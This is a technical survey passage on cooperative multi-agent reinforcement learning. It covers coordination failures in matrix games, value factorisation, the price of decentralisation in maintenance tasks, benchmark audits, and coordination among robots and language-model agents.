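The simplest approach is for each agent to learn as if it were alone. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, call such an agent an independent learner. In a game with one state, it keeps a Q-value for each of its own actions. After taking action $a_i$ and receiving reward $r$, it updates that value:

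$$Q_i(a_i)\leftarrow Q_i(a_i)+\lambda\,\big(r-Q_i(a_i)\big).$$

The learning rate $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far each new reward moves the estimate. A single agent's estimates converge to the true expected rewards if it keeps trying every action and reduces $\lambda$ slowly. With several learners, each agent's expected rewards change as its partners change their policies.

Suppose two agents with three actions each receive these shared rewards:

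| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 | Agent 2: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: action 1** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: action 2** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: action 3** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each matching pair of actions is an equilibrium, and the best one pays 10. At the start of training both agents explore by choosing at random. Agent 1's average rewards are then

$$\frac{10-20+0}{3}=-3.33,\qquad \frac{-20+6+0}{3}=-4.67,\qquad \frac{0+0+4}{3}=1.33.$$

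Action 3 looks best to agent 1, and also to agent 2 because the table is symmetric. Both move towards it and end up in the worst of the three equilibria.

Further experience reinforces the mistake. If agent 2 now plays action 3 in 90% of rounds and each of the others in 5%, agent 1's three actions earn −0.5, −0.7 and 3.6 on average. Yet action 1 would earn 10 if agent 2 always played action 1. The correct Q-value for action 1 is −3.33, −0.5 or 10, depending on the partner's current policy. Garrido-Merchán adds that stored experience goes out of date because it comes from a joint policy the agents no longer follow.

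The idea comes from Claus and Boutilier. In their penalty game, two matching pairs of actions give a reward of 10, a third, safe pair gives 2, and mixing actions from the two good pairs gives a penalty $k \le 0$. Against a random partner, a good action earns $(10+k)/3$ on average and the safe action earns $2/3$, so the safe action has the higher average whenever $k$ is below −8. In simulations averaged over 100 trials, agents reached a good equilibrium less often as the penalty grew. Later researchers call the problem relative overgeneralisation. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it as settling on a worse equilibrium because its actions earn more on average against arbitrary partner actions.

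Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which see their partner's actions, learn a Q-value for every joint action and count how often the partner takes each action. These agents learned that the best joint action has a reward of 10, but they did little better than independent learners because they choose actions by weighting the Q-values by how often they expect each partner action, which gives the same averages that independent learners use. Claus and Boutilier argue, partly informally, that if exploration gradually fades, both kinds of learner almost surely reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one.

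### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier's second example, the climbing game, is still a standard test. *QSIM* (2026), for example, uses a version of it. The original rewards are:

| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 | Agent 2: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: action 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: action 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: action 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Independent learners usually go through three stages:

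1. While both explore at random, action 3 has the highest average for each agent, 3.67 for agent 1 and 1.67 for agent 2. They begin to play (3, 3), which pays 5.
2. Agent 2 finds that action 2 pays 6 against agent 1's action 3, and switches.
3. Agent 1 finds that action 2 now pays 7, and switches as well.

Neither agent can then improve alone, because moving to action 1 brings a penalty of 30 unless the other moves at the same time. If agent 2 chooses only between actions 1 and 2, agent 1 should choose action 1 only if agent 2 does so more than 77% of the time. Brief exploration by one agent will not make the other switch to action 1.

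One remedy is optimistic learning, in which an agent values an action by its reward when the partner responds well, instead of by its average reward. In the climbing game, an optimistic agent 1 values its three actions at 11, 7 and 6, so it chooses action 1. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) applies a version of this idea to neural networks that play the game 25 times in a row, where the maximum return is 275. The optimistic method reached this maximum, while the three other methods got 150 to 175. In a repeated penalty game with $k$ between −25 and −100, it reached the maximum of 250 and the others got 50.

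Optimism can mislead agents when several plans are equally good or when rewards are random. Claus and Boutilier found that a purely optimistic learner did poorly in their penalty game because it could not tell which of the two good pairs its partner was aiming for. When the learner also weighted each action by how likely the partner was to match it, it reached a good equilibrium in every run. With random rewards, an agent that remembers only its best result can overvalue an action. If (3, 3) gave 14 or −4 with equal probability instead of a certain 5, such an agent would value action 3 at 14 and prefer it to the 11.

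### Training together, acting apart

Agents that must act on private observations can often share all their information while they train, for example in a simulator. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution. Its two main forms are centralised critics and value factorisation.

In an actor-critic method, each agent's policy is called the actor. A second function, the critic, estimates values that show whether the actor's choices turned out better or worse than expected. A centralised critic uses all agents' observations, and sometimes their actions or the full state, while each actor uses only its own agent's history. After training, the agents no longer need the critic.

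*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares centralised and decentralised critics on the climbing game over 50 runs per method and finds that both lead to poor equilibria. The reason is similar to the one for joint-action learners. The centralised critic may correctly estimate that (1, 1) gives a reward of 11, but the update to agent 1's policy still averages over the actions agent 2 currently takes.

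To show one agent's contribution more clearly, a related technique subtracts from the shared reward what the team would have earned if that agent had taken a fixed default action. Garrido-Merchán proves that this does not change the deterministic equilibria or the switches by which a single agent can improve. The subtraction can therefore reduce noise in learning, but it cannot give either agent an incentive to switch away from (2, 2) on its own.

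### Splitting the joint value into individual values

Value factorisation trains one Q-function for the whole team but builds it from individual utilities $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$, where $h_i$ is agent $i$'s local history. Each agent later chooses the action with the highest utility of its own. This selects the best joint action only if

$$\arg\max_a Q(h,a)=\Big(\arg\max_{a_1}Q_1(h_1,a_1),\dots,\arg\max_{a_n}Q_n(h_n,a_n)\Big),$$

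where $h$ is the joint history. Researchers call this the individual-global-max condition: the agents' own best actions must together form the best joint action.

Two methods from 2018 guarantee the condition by restricting the form of $Q$. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add the utilities, so $Q=\sum_i Q_i$. QMIX combines them with a learned function that never decreases when any utility increases. Under either method, an agent that raises its own utility never lowers the estimated team value.

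The restriction also limits which rewards the methods can represent. Suppose VDN is trained on every joint action of the climbing game equally often and minimises the squared error. The best sum of utilities then predicts −9.2 for (1, 1), where the true reward is 11, and 8.8 for (3, 3), where the true reward is 5, so the agents choose (3, 3).

QMIX is more flexible, but its function never decreases in either agent's utility, so it must rank agent 1's actions in the same order whatever agent 2 does. In the climbing game, action 1 is agent 1's best action if agent 2 plays action 1 and its worst if agent 2 plays action 2. So no QMIX function can reproduce the table, however much data it is trained on.

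Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained both methods on the climbing game. The best VDN run valued (1, 1) at −8.95 and chose agent 1's action 3 with agent 2's action 2, which gives a reward of 6. That joint action is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 could raise the reward to 7 by switching to action 2. The best QMIX run chose (1, 1) and valued it at 11.10, but it valued all five joint actions that involve action 2 at −9.54, close to their true average of −9.4. QMIX therefore avoided the contradiction by treating those five as equally bad.

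The climbing game satisfies the individual-global-max condition, since utilities of 1 for action 1 and 0 for the others would select the best joint action, (1, 1). But training favours a good fit across all the joint actions that the agents try, and the best fit may put the maximum in the wrong place. A poor fit can still select the best joint action. Garrido-Merchán gives a game in which the reward is 8 if both agents choose the first action, 0 if both choose the second and −12 otherwise. The best additive fit is wrong by 8 for every joint action, but its maximum is still where both agents choose the first action.

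Bhustali and colleagues compared nine algorithms on the climbing game over 30 training runs each, with 25 rounds per episode. The two algorithms that learn a single joint policy consistently earned 275. DCMAC, which gives every agent all the information but chooses the agents' actions independently, always settled at 175. IACC, which has a centralised critic and separate actors, usually earned 175 and reached 275 in only a few runs. VDN earned at most 150. The game has no hidden state or observations, so the gap between 275 and 175 comes entirely from how the agents learn.

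### Four machines and a near-optimal baseline

Bhustali and colleagues' main experiment uses a more realistic task, in which four agents inspect and repair a system that wears out. Each agent manages one of the system's four components. A component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and its condition only gets worse unless the agent repairs it. At each step the agent does nothing, inspects the component with an imperfect sensor or repairs it.

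Repairing the four components costs 50, 30, 80 and 90 respectively, inspections cost between 3 and 8, and any intervention adds a fixed cost of 4. At every step, the team also pays 750 times the probability that the whole system has failed. The discount factor is 0.8, and the team aims to minimise the total expected cost.

The system works as long as at least $k$ of its four components work. With $k=4$ it is a series system, which fails if any component fails. With $k=1$ it is a parallel system, which needs only one working component. Lower values of $k$ mean more redundancy and make coordination harder, because an agent's best choice depends more on what the others are maintaining.

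Four components are few enough for a centralised planner. Bhustali and colleagues used SARSOP, a POMDP planner that sees all four agents' observations and chooses all four actions, and improved its policy by looking one step ahead. They define the price of decentralisation as

$$\frac{C_{\text{dec}}-C^*}{C^*},$$

where $C_{\text{dec}}$ is the cost of the learned decentralised policy and $C^*$ is the cost of the best centralised one.

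They trained each algorithm 10 times from different random starts. Methods that reuse stored experience had 2.5 million steps, and the two that need fresh experience for every update, MAPPO and IPPO, had 20 million. Bhustali and colleagues tested each run at 11 points in training with 100,000 simulations and kept its best policy. The losses below follow from the costs that they report for the best run of each algorithm:

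| Algorithm | $k=4$ (series) | $k=3$ | $k=2$ | $k=1$ (parallel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN (one joint policy) | 0.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| JAC (one joint policy) | 0.3% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| DCMAC (all information, separate choices) | 0.3% | 2.4% | 4.2% | 6.8% |
| IACC (centralised critic) | 0.2% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| MAPPO (centralised critic) | 0.1% | 2.1% | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| QMIX | 0.0% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 12.5% |
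| VDN | −0.1% | 1.8% | 7.5% | 15.4% |
| IAC (independent) | 1.2% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 14.9% |
| IPPO (independent) | 0.2% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Best fixed maintenance rule | 22.1% | 18.0% | 15.0% | 39.2% |

The mean loss of the seven algorithms from DCMAC to IPPO is 0.3% in the series system and 10.3% in the parallel one. IACC has the smallest loss of the seven in the parallel system, at 6.3%. VDN's slight gain over the baseline in the series system is within the simulation error. Every learned policy in the table costs much less than the best fixed maintenance rule, so a comparison with that rule alone would not have shown the losses.

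The trend also appeared in systems of two and three components, without the fixed cost of intervening, and with half the failure penalty. To check their code, Bhustali and colleagues ran three of the algorithms with a separate software library and saw the same pattern.

The table shows the best of 10 runs, so a typical run does worse. In the parallel system, the 10 IACC runs lose 10.7% on average, and the worst MAPPO run loses 30%. Two of the 10 IAC runs cost more than four times as much as the baseline. Bhustali and colleagues also chose the algorithms' settings on the $k=3$ system, which may have disadvantaged some of them on other systems.

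A two-component example helps explain why redundancy is hard for value factorisation. Both components have failed, repairs cost 50 and 30, and a system failure costs 240. The best plan is to repair both components in a series system, but only the cheaper one in a parallel system. In both systems, an additive fit to the four joint actions estimates the advantage of repairing over waiting as $240/2-50=70$ for agent 1 and $240/2-30=90$ for agent 2. Both agents therefore repair, which is right in the series system but costs 80 instead of 30 in the parallel one.

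QMIX cannot reproduce the parallel system's costs either, because agent 1 should repair if agent 2 waits, and wait if agent 2 repairs. Bhustali and colleagues conclude that QMIX cannot represent the optimal joint action, but their proof shows only that it cannot represent the whole table of costs. QMIX would still select the optimal joint action if agent 1's utility favoured waiting and agent 2's favoured repairing.

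In the parallel system, the centralised planner maintains components 1 and 2 and lets the two expensive ones fail. The best IACC policy does the same without any inspections. Agents 1 and 2 each repair every five steps, at different times, although neither observes the time. After a repair, each agent's belief about its own component shifts steadily towards worse conditions, and the agent repairs again when the belief reaches a certain level. The best DCMAC policy maintains only component 2.

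### Missing information and learning error

The baseline in this study is the best centralised policy, which has full information. The measured loss therefore includes both the loss that even the best decentralised policy must incur because its agents cannot share observations and the further loss that arises because the algorithm fails to find that policy. Bhustali and colleagues acknowledge that the price of decentralisation mixes these effects.

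In the two-rescuer problem, the loss from decentralisation can be separated from the loss from imperfect learning. With $p=-2$, rescuers with pooled signals earn 6.0 and the best decentralised policy earns 5.36, so decentralised agents that learned perfectly would still earn 10.7% less than the centralised baseline. With $p=-20$, the shortfall would be 100%, because the best decentralised value is 0.

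Nobody has computed the best decentralised policy for the four-component system, but it can cost no more than the best decentralised policy found by learning. In the parallel system that is IACC's policy, which loses 6.3%, so missing information accounts for at most that much. The six algorithms whose agents act on local information lose 10.9% on average, so learning error accounts for at least 4.6 percentage points of that average, and for at least 9.1 points of VDN's loss.

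DCMAC's loss, 6.8% in the parallel system, is entirely learning error, because its agents have the same information as the baseline and separate agents that see everything can carry out an optimal deterministic plan. For $k=3$, DDQN, a fully centralised learner, loses more than the average decentralised algorithm, so the loss there is not evidence that decentralisation worsens performance.

The baseline is also only approximately optimal. SARSOP computes upper and lower bounds on the best cost, and these had not met after 48 hours. For the parallel system, the lower bound is 43.67 and the baseline policy costs 50.41, so the true losses could be larger than the reported ones. But two centralised learners, DDQN and JAC, reached costs of 50.81 and 50.89 by a different method, which suggests that the baseline is close to the optimum.

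### Whether popular benchmarks need memory or private information

Most learning research uses larger benchmarks that have no known best policy. Their designers usually describe them as Dec-POMDPs, but a high score doesn't show that agents can cope with private information unless the task requires them to.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), in which teams of units fight battles from a video game, has a well-known flaw. The 2023 paper introducing its successor, SMACv2, reported that policies could win on many of the original maps using only the current time step and none of their observations. SMACv2 redesigned the maps to make hidden information matter.

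Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, built a small game to test the same weakness. Four agents each choose an action and predict the other agents' actions, and the shared reward depends on how accurate the predictions are. Each agent sees only its two neighbours' previous actions. Some agents were "blind", with no observations at all. The scores, averaged over 10 runs, were:

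| Agents | All four learn together | Two partners replaced by fixed ones |
|---|---|---|
| With memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Blind agents do almost as well because all four can settle on predictable actions, a learned convention. When two of them are paired with partners that do not follow it, scores fall by about half. Tessera and colleagues then trained agents from the start alongside two partners that repeated a cycle of actions, starting at a random point in the cycle. Agents with memory learned to recognise the cycle, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The same algorithms therefore learn to use their observations when a convention is not enough.

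For single agents, *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) proposes choosing test problems in which better handling of hidden information measurably improves performance. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, carried out a multi-agent audit with a similar aim. They trained IPPO and MAPPO, with and without memory, on 37 scenarios, with 10 runs each. They counted a scenario as benefiting from memory if agents with memory scored significantly higher and their actions depended on their history. A second test asked whether one agent's observations and history helped predict another's action, beyond what the other agent's own observations and history already revealed. The numbers of scenarios that passed are:

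| Benchmark | What the agents do | Memory helps | Partner's information predicts actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | move and signal on a plane | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | fight StarCraft-like battles | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, revised maps | the same, with SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | control parts of one robot body | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | play a card game with hidden hands | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
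| Overcooked | cook together in a visible kitchen | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | the same, with hidden information | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Memory helped in 16 of the 37 scenarios (43%), but this figure depends strongly on which scenarios the audit includes. Memory helped on every SMAX map, whereas agents in the original Overcooked kitchens observe everything and so have no need for memory. The clearest cases against the usual description are MaBrax and Overcooked V2, where agents lack some information but memory helped in only one of their 16 scenarios.

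The second test, which 26 scenarios passed, is much weaker evidence. In a Dec-POMDP, an agent chooses its action from its own history and perhaps a private random draw. Once that history is known, a partner's information cannot improve a prediction of the action, so the measure's true value is zero for any decentralised policy. For example, a rescuer who follows its signal goes left after a "left" signal, whatever its partner has heard. A positive estimate suggests that the statistical method, which must summarise long histories from limited data, has not fully accounted for the agent's own history. The comparison with shuffled actions does not remove this error, because shuffling also breaks the link between an agent's action and its own history.

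In one MPE scenario, a speaker sees the goal and sends messages to a listener, which must reach the goal but cannot see which one it is. Blocking the messages would test more directly how much the team depends on information that only the speaker has. Tessera and colleagues found that the speaker's past helped predict the listener's next action more in this scenario than in the two other MPE scenarios. This third measure leaves out the listener's latest observation, so a message that has just arrived can make it positive.

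The memory results show what IPPO and MAPPO learned, which may differ from what the tasks require. Hanabi players see their partners' cards but not their own and must infer their hands from hints, so a record of past hints should be useful. Agents with memory did no better in Hanabi, and Tessera and colleagues attribute this to the two algorithms failing to use the memory. Limited-memory planners can measure the need for memory more directly in problems small enough for planning, as in the tests of RS-CPI on the tiger problem.

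## Robots and language-model teams treated as decentralised decision problems

Most of the planners and learners described so far worked on tasks that researchers had built as decision problems. For a robot team or a group of language models, someone first has to write down a tuple that defines the problem. Researchers can then solve it for the best joint policy, train policies on it by trial and error, or use it only to describe the task. The studies in this section solve only a few games that can be analysed by hand, so nobody knows how far the teams are from the optimum on the other tasks.

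### Two robots learning to score a goal

In *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation*, Labiosa and Hanna (2025) trained policies for two small humanoid NAO robots that had to score a soccer goal together. The training problem is a stochastic game with a shared reward. Each agent sees the positions of the ball, its teammate and any opponent, and chooses how to walk and turn and whether to kick. The agents learn independently but share one set of neural-network weights.

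The simulator treats robots as rectangles that move exactly as instructed, and it slows the ball at a fixed rate. These deliberate simplifications make it about 30 times as fast as a detailed simulator. On the real robots, the learned policy makes only the high-level choices, while software from B-Human, a team that competes in the RoboCup robot soccer tournament, locates objects and controls the legs.

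Labiosa and Hanna tested three starting layouts on an empty field and three with a stationary defender, with ten physical trials per layout. Their success rates correspond to these numbers of goals:

| Training setup | Empty field | With defender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 27 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 50 of 60 |
| Simulated robots walk too fast | 20 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 37 of 60 |
| Simulated robots have their true size | 10 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 31 of 60 |
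| No randomness when a robot bumps the ball | 13 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 17 of 60 |

The full method simulates the robots at about four times their real size, and Labiosa and Hanna suggest that the robots learned to keep their distance from each other as a result. Agents trained without random ball contact learned to push the ball to the goal instead of kicking it, which works only if the ball rolls predictably.

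The learned policies were compared with B-Human's hand-written behaviour only in a detailed simulator, with 100 trials per layout. The average success rates were close, at 88% for the learned policies and 91% for B-Human, but B-Human's robots scored sooner from all six layouts.

The real robots had to estimate the state from their cameras, and some trials failed because a robot did not detect the defender. The task on the field was therefore partially observable, although the training problem was not.

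### A robot that does not know its partner's goal

In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot with six degrees of freedom build a structure from nine coloured pieces on a 4×4×4 grid. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and the structure must match both. The state consists of the pieces placed, the pieces left, the two target pictures and whose turn it is. Each partner sees all of this except the other's picture.

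Because everything else is common knowledge, the task suits the coordinator of Nayyar and colleagues, who would hold a belief over the hidden pictures and issue prescriptions. Mangalindan and colleagues judge an exact solution impractical, since the prescriptions must cover messages as well as physical actions. They use the Dec-POMDP as a guide to designing the robot's software. The robot keeps a belief $b$ over the person's picture $g$ and updates it after each move or message $e$:

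$$b'(g)\propto q(e\mid g)\,b(g).$$

Here $q(e\mid g)$ is the probability that a person with picture $g$ would do $e$. Calculating it properly could require solving a planning problem for every possible picture. Instead, a language model lists what a person with each picture would probably do, and in a second call it compares the list with what the person did. In further calls it chooses a sub-goal and an action, and an ordinary program rejects physically impossible moves.

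Five graduate students each worked with the real robot under three conditions. They finished every time in the first two, taking 5.2 steps on average with the full system and 6.4 when the robot did not infer their picture. The third condition used policies that two simulated agents had learned together. One student finished, and the other four gave up in frustration after eight to fourteen steps. Average trust scores were 68.6 before the experiment and 84.9, 81.1 and 57.1 after the three conditions, in that order.

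Five participants are enough to show that the learned policy failed, but a difference of 1.2 steps is too small to show that inferring the picture helps. The inference was also easy because the robot had only four candidate pictures to consider.

### A language-model team written as a tuple

Language models that work on one task with separate contexts have private information by construction, because each model knows only the text it has been shown and has written. Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, define the whole tuple and train on it. In one of their tasks, an "explorer" can only read files and an "editor" can only change them:

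| Part of the model | Language-model team | File task |
|---|---|---|
| State | what the system can check, plus what only the user knows | the folders and files |
| Observation | the text of an agent's next prompt | search results for the explorer, messages for the editor |
| Action | one complete response | a message and at most one command |
| Local history | earlier prompts and responses that fit in the context window | what each agent has read and written |
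| Reward | one number for the team, from the checkable state and the joint action | credit for progress, penalties for errors |
| Horizon | number of turns | 4 |

The editor can move, copy or delete a file only if it learned the file's location in an earlier turn, so the explorer must first find the file and report its location.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of up to 160 tokens, an agent has about $10^{800}$ possible responses, too many for any exact planner. Chen and colleagues therefore start from a small pretrained model, Qwen3-4B, and fine-tune it by reinforcement learning with a centralised critic.

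The method gives each agent a second, much smaller network that reads a structured summary of what the agent knows and carries a vector of numbers from turn to turn. The agent bases its actions on its text history and this vector, and the critic estimates the team's value from both agents' vectors. During training, the small network also learns to predict hidden facts, such as which pillars can support a bridge, and the type of action the partner will take next. The simulator provides the correct answers, which are available only during training.

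Chen and colleagues tested it on six tasks with two agents and two to four turns, over five training runs. The table gives success rates in per cent, or answer-match scores for the two search tasks:

| Task | Test cases | One trained agent | Two agents, ordinary critic | Two agents, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources in Minecraft | 7 | 70.1 | 78.4 | 92.8 |
| Building a bridge in Minecraft | 3 | 30.1 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
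| Searching in two languages | 30 | 51.9 | 45.1 | 53.2 |
| Searching texts and tables | 15 | 19.7 | 47.6 | 58.5 |
| Operating a simulated phone | 15 | 55.8 | 59.2 | 77.5 |
| Managing files | 13 | 66.9 | 58.9 | 73.0 |

In the two-language search and the file task, one agent did better than two agents with an ordinary critic. A single agent can read a file and then change it without passing anything on, whereas two agents spend turns on messages. In the two-language search, the new method's lead over the single agent is well within the variation between training runs.

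The new method did best on all six tasks, but the test sets are small, and the bridge task has only three maps. The cause of the gain is also uncertain, because the new method's agents receive a structured summary that the ordinary critic's agents lack, and Chen and colleagues did not test the summary without the extra prediction tasks. They call the vector a belief, but it is not a probability distribution over the state and the partner's history. They prove only that the critic loses nothing if the vectors already contain everything relevant to future rewards.

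### Seeing, sharing and predicting

Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) asked in *Observe, Share, or Predict?* which information about a partner helps two language-model agents tidy a simulated house. One agent controls a robot and the other controls a simulated human. Only the human can clean, fill or switch on objects. Each agent sees only what is in its own field of view, and the agents cannot send messages. The models follow a prompt, and the researchers did not solve a Dec-POMDP or train on one. The simulator executes the models' chosen actions without errors.

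The experiment switches three features on or off in every combination:

- **Sight of the partner:** an agent in the same room as its partner sees what the partner is doing and what it currently perceives.
- **Knowledge exchange:** when the agents share a room, their records of where objects are become identical, without error or delay.
- **Prediction:** before choosing its own action, each agent must predict its partner's next one.

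Szlatincsán and colleagues ran all eight combinations with four language models on the same 1,000 tasks, once each. Without prediction, the success rates and, in brackets, the average numbers of simulator steps were:

| Model | Neither | Sight | Exchange | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% (4,214) | 58.8% (4,022) | 54.3% (4,914) | 62.3% (3,781) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% (3,056) | 76.2% (3,425) | 76.9% (3,041) | 77.5% (3,095) |
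| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4% (4,118) | 81.2% (3,193) | 79.9% (3,081) | 81.1% (2,911) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3% (3,857) | 83.6% (3,112) | 82.2% (2,951) | 82.4% (2,794) |

For Gemini and DeepSeek, either kind of information shortened the task by about a fifth or more but barely changed the success rate. Seeing the partner also reduced unnecessary rearrangements for every model, for example from 38.2% to 28.1% of DeepSeek's actions.

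Extra information cannot hurt an optimal team, but these models are not optimal. The smallest one lost 6.6 percentage points when it received only the exchanged knowledge, about three times the standard error of a difference between two runs. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the small model could not tell which changes in its records its partner had caused, but they did not test this.

Asking agents to predict their partner's actions lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 points. The predictions were often wrong. In the partially observable setting, the best result was 35.4% correct for the type of action, not counting predictions that named the action the partner was already carrying out. The researchers attribute the lower success rate to agents leaving jobs undone because they expect their partner to do them. The instruction also made the prompts longer,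 which may account for part of the loss.

### Partners from separate training runs

Agents that train together learn to suit each other. Researchers call a test with the training partner self-play, and a test that pairs agents from separate training runs cross-play. If runs $i$ and $j$ produce the joint policies $\pi^i$ and $\pi^j$, and $J$ is the expected total reward, the cross-play score is

$$\tfrac12\big[J(\pi_1^i,\pi_2^j)+J(\pi_1^j,\pi_2^i)\big].$$

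Agents from two optimal teams can score zero when paired with each other. In Boutilier's left/right game, one training run may produce agents that always go left and another may produce agents that always go right. Each team earns 1 in self-play, but a mixed pair never matches. Both runs found an optimal joint policy, so better training would not help. A designed convention would help, but only if both developers had adopted the same one.

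Hu and colleagues introduced this problem in 2020 as zero-shot coordination. Developers train their agents separately and may agree in advance only on a general learning rule, not on how to play a particular game. Hu and colleagues proposed a rule called other-play, which prevents an agent from relying on differences between interchangeable options.

For example, suppose two agents each pull one of ten levers and receive a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so agents from two different runs match with probability $1/9$ and earn 0.11 on average. Under other-play an agent has no way to single out one of the nine, so it pulls the tenth lever and earns 0.9 with any partner trained the same way.

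A similar failure occurred in Mangalindan and colleagues' construction task. In simulation, two policies that had learned together finished all ten episodes, in five steps on average. When one of them was paired with a language-model planner, the pair failed all ten. A pair of language-model planners succeeded in six, so a weak planner alone does not explain the mixed pair's failures.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models on small cooperative games. They used the Dec-POMDP to describe the games and define the scores, and did not train the models. In their Cat & Dog game, Alice sees an animal that a wall hides from Bob, and Bob tries to name it. The team gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a lamp at no penalty or remove the wall for a penalty of 5. She can also end the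 game for a reward of 1, and Bob can decline to guess for a reward of 0.5.

Signalling with the lamp earns 10 if Alice and Bob have agreed on a code, but nothing in the game determines whether "on" means cat or dog. If Bob always guesses, and reads the lamp as Alice intends with probability $q$, signalling earns $20q-10$ on average. Removing the wall always earns $10-5=5$, so Alice should signal only if $q$ is above 0.75. If they are strangers, $q$ is 0.5 and signalling earns 0 on average.

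The models often signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for cat and GPT-5.2 read it as dog, and each justified its choice as the natural one. Models also failed with copies of themselves. Hayler and colleagues then added a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, and repeated the test on a similar ten-round game in which partners can learn each other's code:

| Model | Instruction | One round: average reward | One round: failures | Ten rounds: average reward | Ten rounds: failures |
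|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | no | −0.75 | 53% | 95.80 | 4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | yes | 5.00 | 0% | 50.00 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | no | 4.50 | 9% | 82.71 | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | yes | 5.00 | 0% | 50.00 | 0% |

The instruction removed the failures in both games, but in the ten-round game the models then played safe in every round. This gave up as many as 46 points, because they no longer developed a code that would have worked. The instruction is also a shared convention, though a general one, since all the developers must agree to use it.

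More capable models did not always do better. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 74% of trials, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 11%, less often than GPT-5.2.

Language models can also use the meaning of words, which can help or hinder their coordination. In one version of the lever problem, one lever gives a reward of 1.01 and another is marked by a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Alphabetical order is no more reliable as a code, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German.

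Language models do better than trained policies on some tasks. In another of the games, two agents must both leave a safe equilibrium to reach the best outcome, as in the climbing game. MAPPO and QMIX usually stay at the safe equilibrium, but several language models found the better policy by reasoning from the rules.

### Simulation, laboratory and operation

The soccer and construction studies tested real robots in the laboratory. The experiments with language-model teams all took place in software, including the one with a "human" partner.

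Warehouses already run large fleets of robots. *Late Autumn* (2026) describes their coordination as multi-agent path finding, in which a planning layer assigns tasks to robots and plans collision-free paths for all of them. This is closer to the single controller of an MMDP than to a Dec-POMDP, because the system can track every robot and the robots don't have to act on private observations. The paper models the floor of one existing warehouse and notes that engineers must understand and trust a change before it reaches the physical robots.

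The evidence for decentralised learning in warehouses comes from simulation. *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025) compares QMIX, independent learners and a centralised critic on package delivery. QMIX did best, and its agents then delivered packages in a second simulator. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) studies how to choose and assign storage containers in centres where people and robots work together. It also uses a simulator, which leaves out low-level physical detail.

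*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on past data. When companies use reinforcement learning in production, it usually improves one part of an existing system. Meta's advertising system, for example, uses it to tune the settings of a bidding controller. Such a component is a single learner inside a conventional system, so its success provides little evidence about teams of learned policies acting on private information.

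Hayler and colleagues mention two real-world cases, without measurements of teamwork. The coding tool Cursor combines agents built on models from different companies. A 2024 video shows two Waymo self-driving cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other go first. The Waymo case also shows a limit of the theorem that deterministic policies are enough, because that theorem lets a planner give each agent a different policy. If two cars must follow the same rule and see the same situation, any deterministic rule makes both go or both wait. If each instead independently goes with probability one half, exactly one goes in half of the attempts on average.

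### How well the assumptions fit

**Shared reward.** The construction robot's objective rewards success and penalises delay and invalid moves, but it has no term for the person's frustration, which ended four of the five trials of the learned policy. Chen and colleagues compute rewards from the state that the system can check, so a wish known only to the user affects the reward only if it has an effect the system can check. In the household study, the robot usually finished first and left the simulated human working alone, which a team success rate does not measure.

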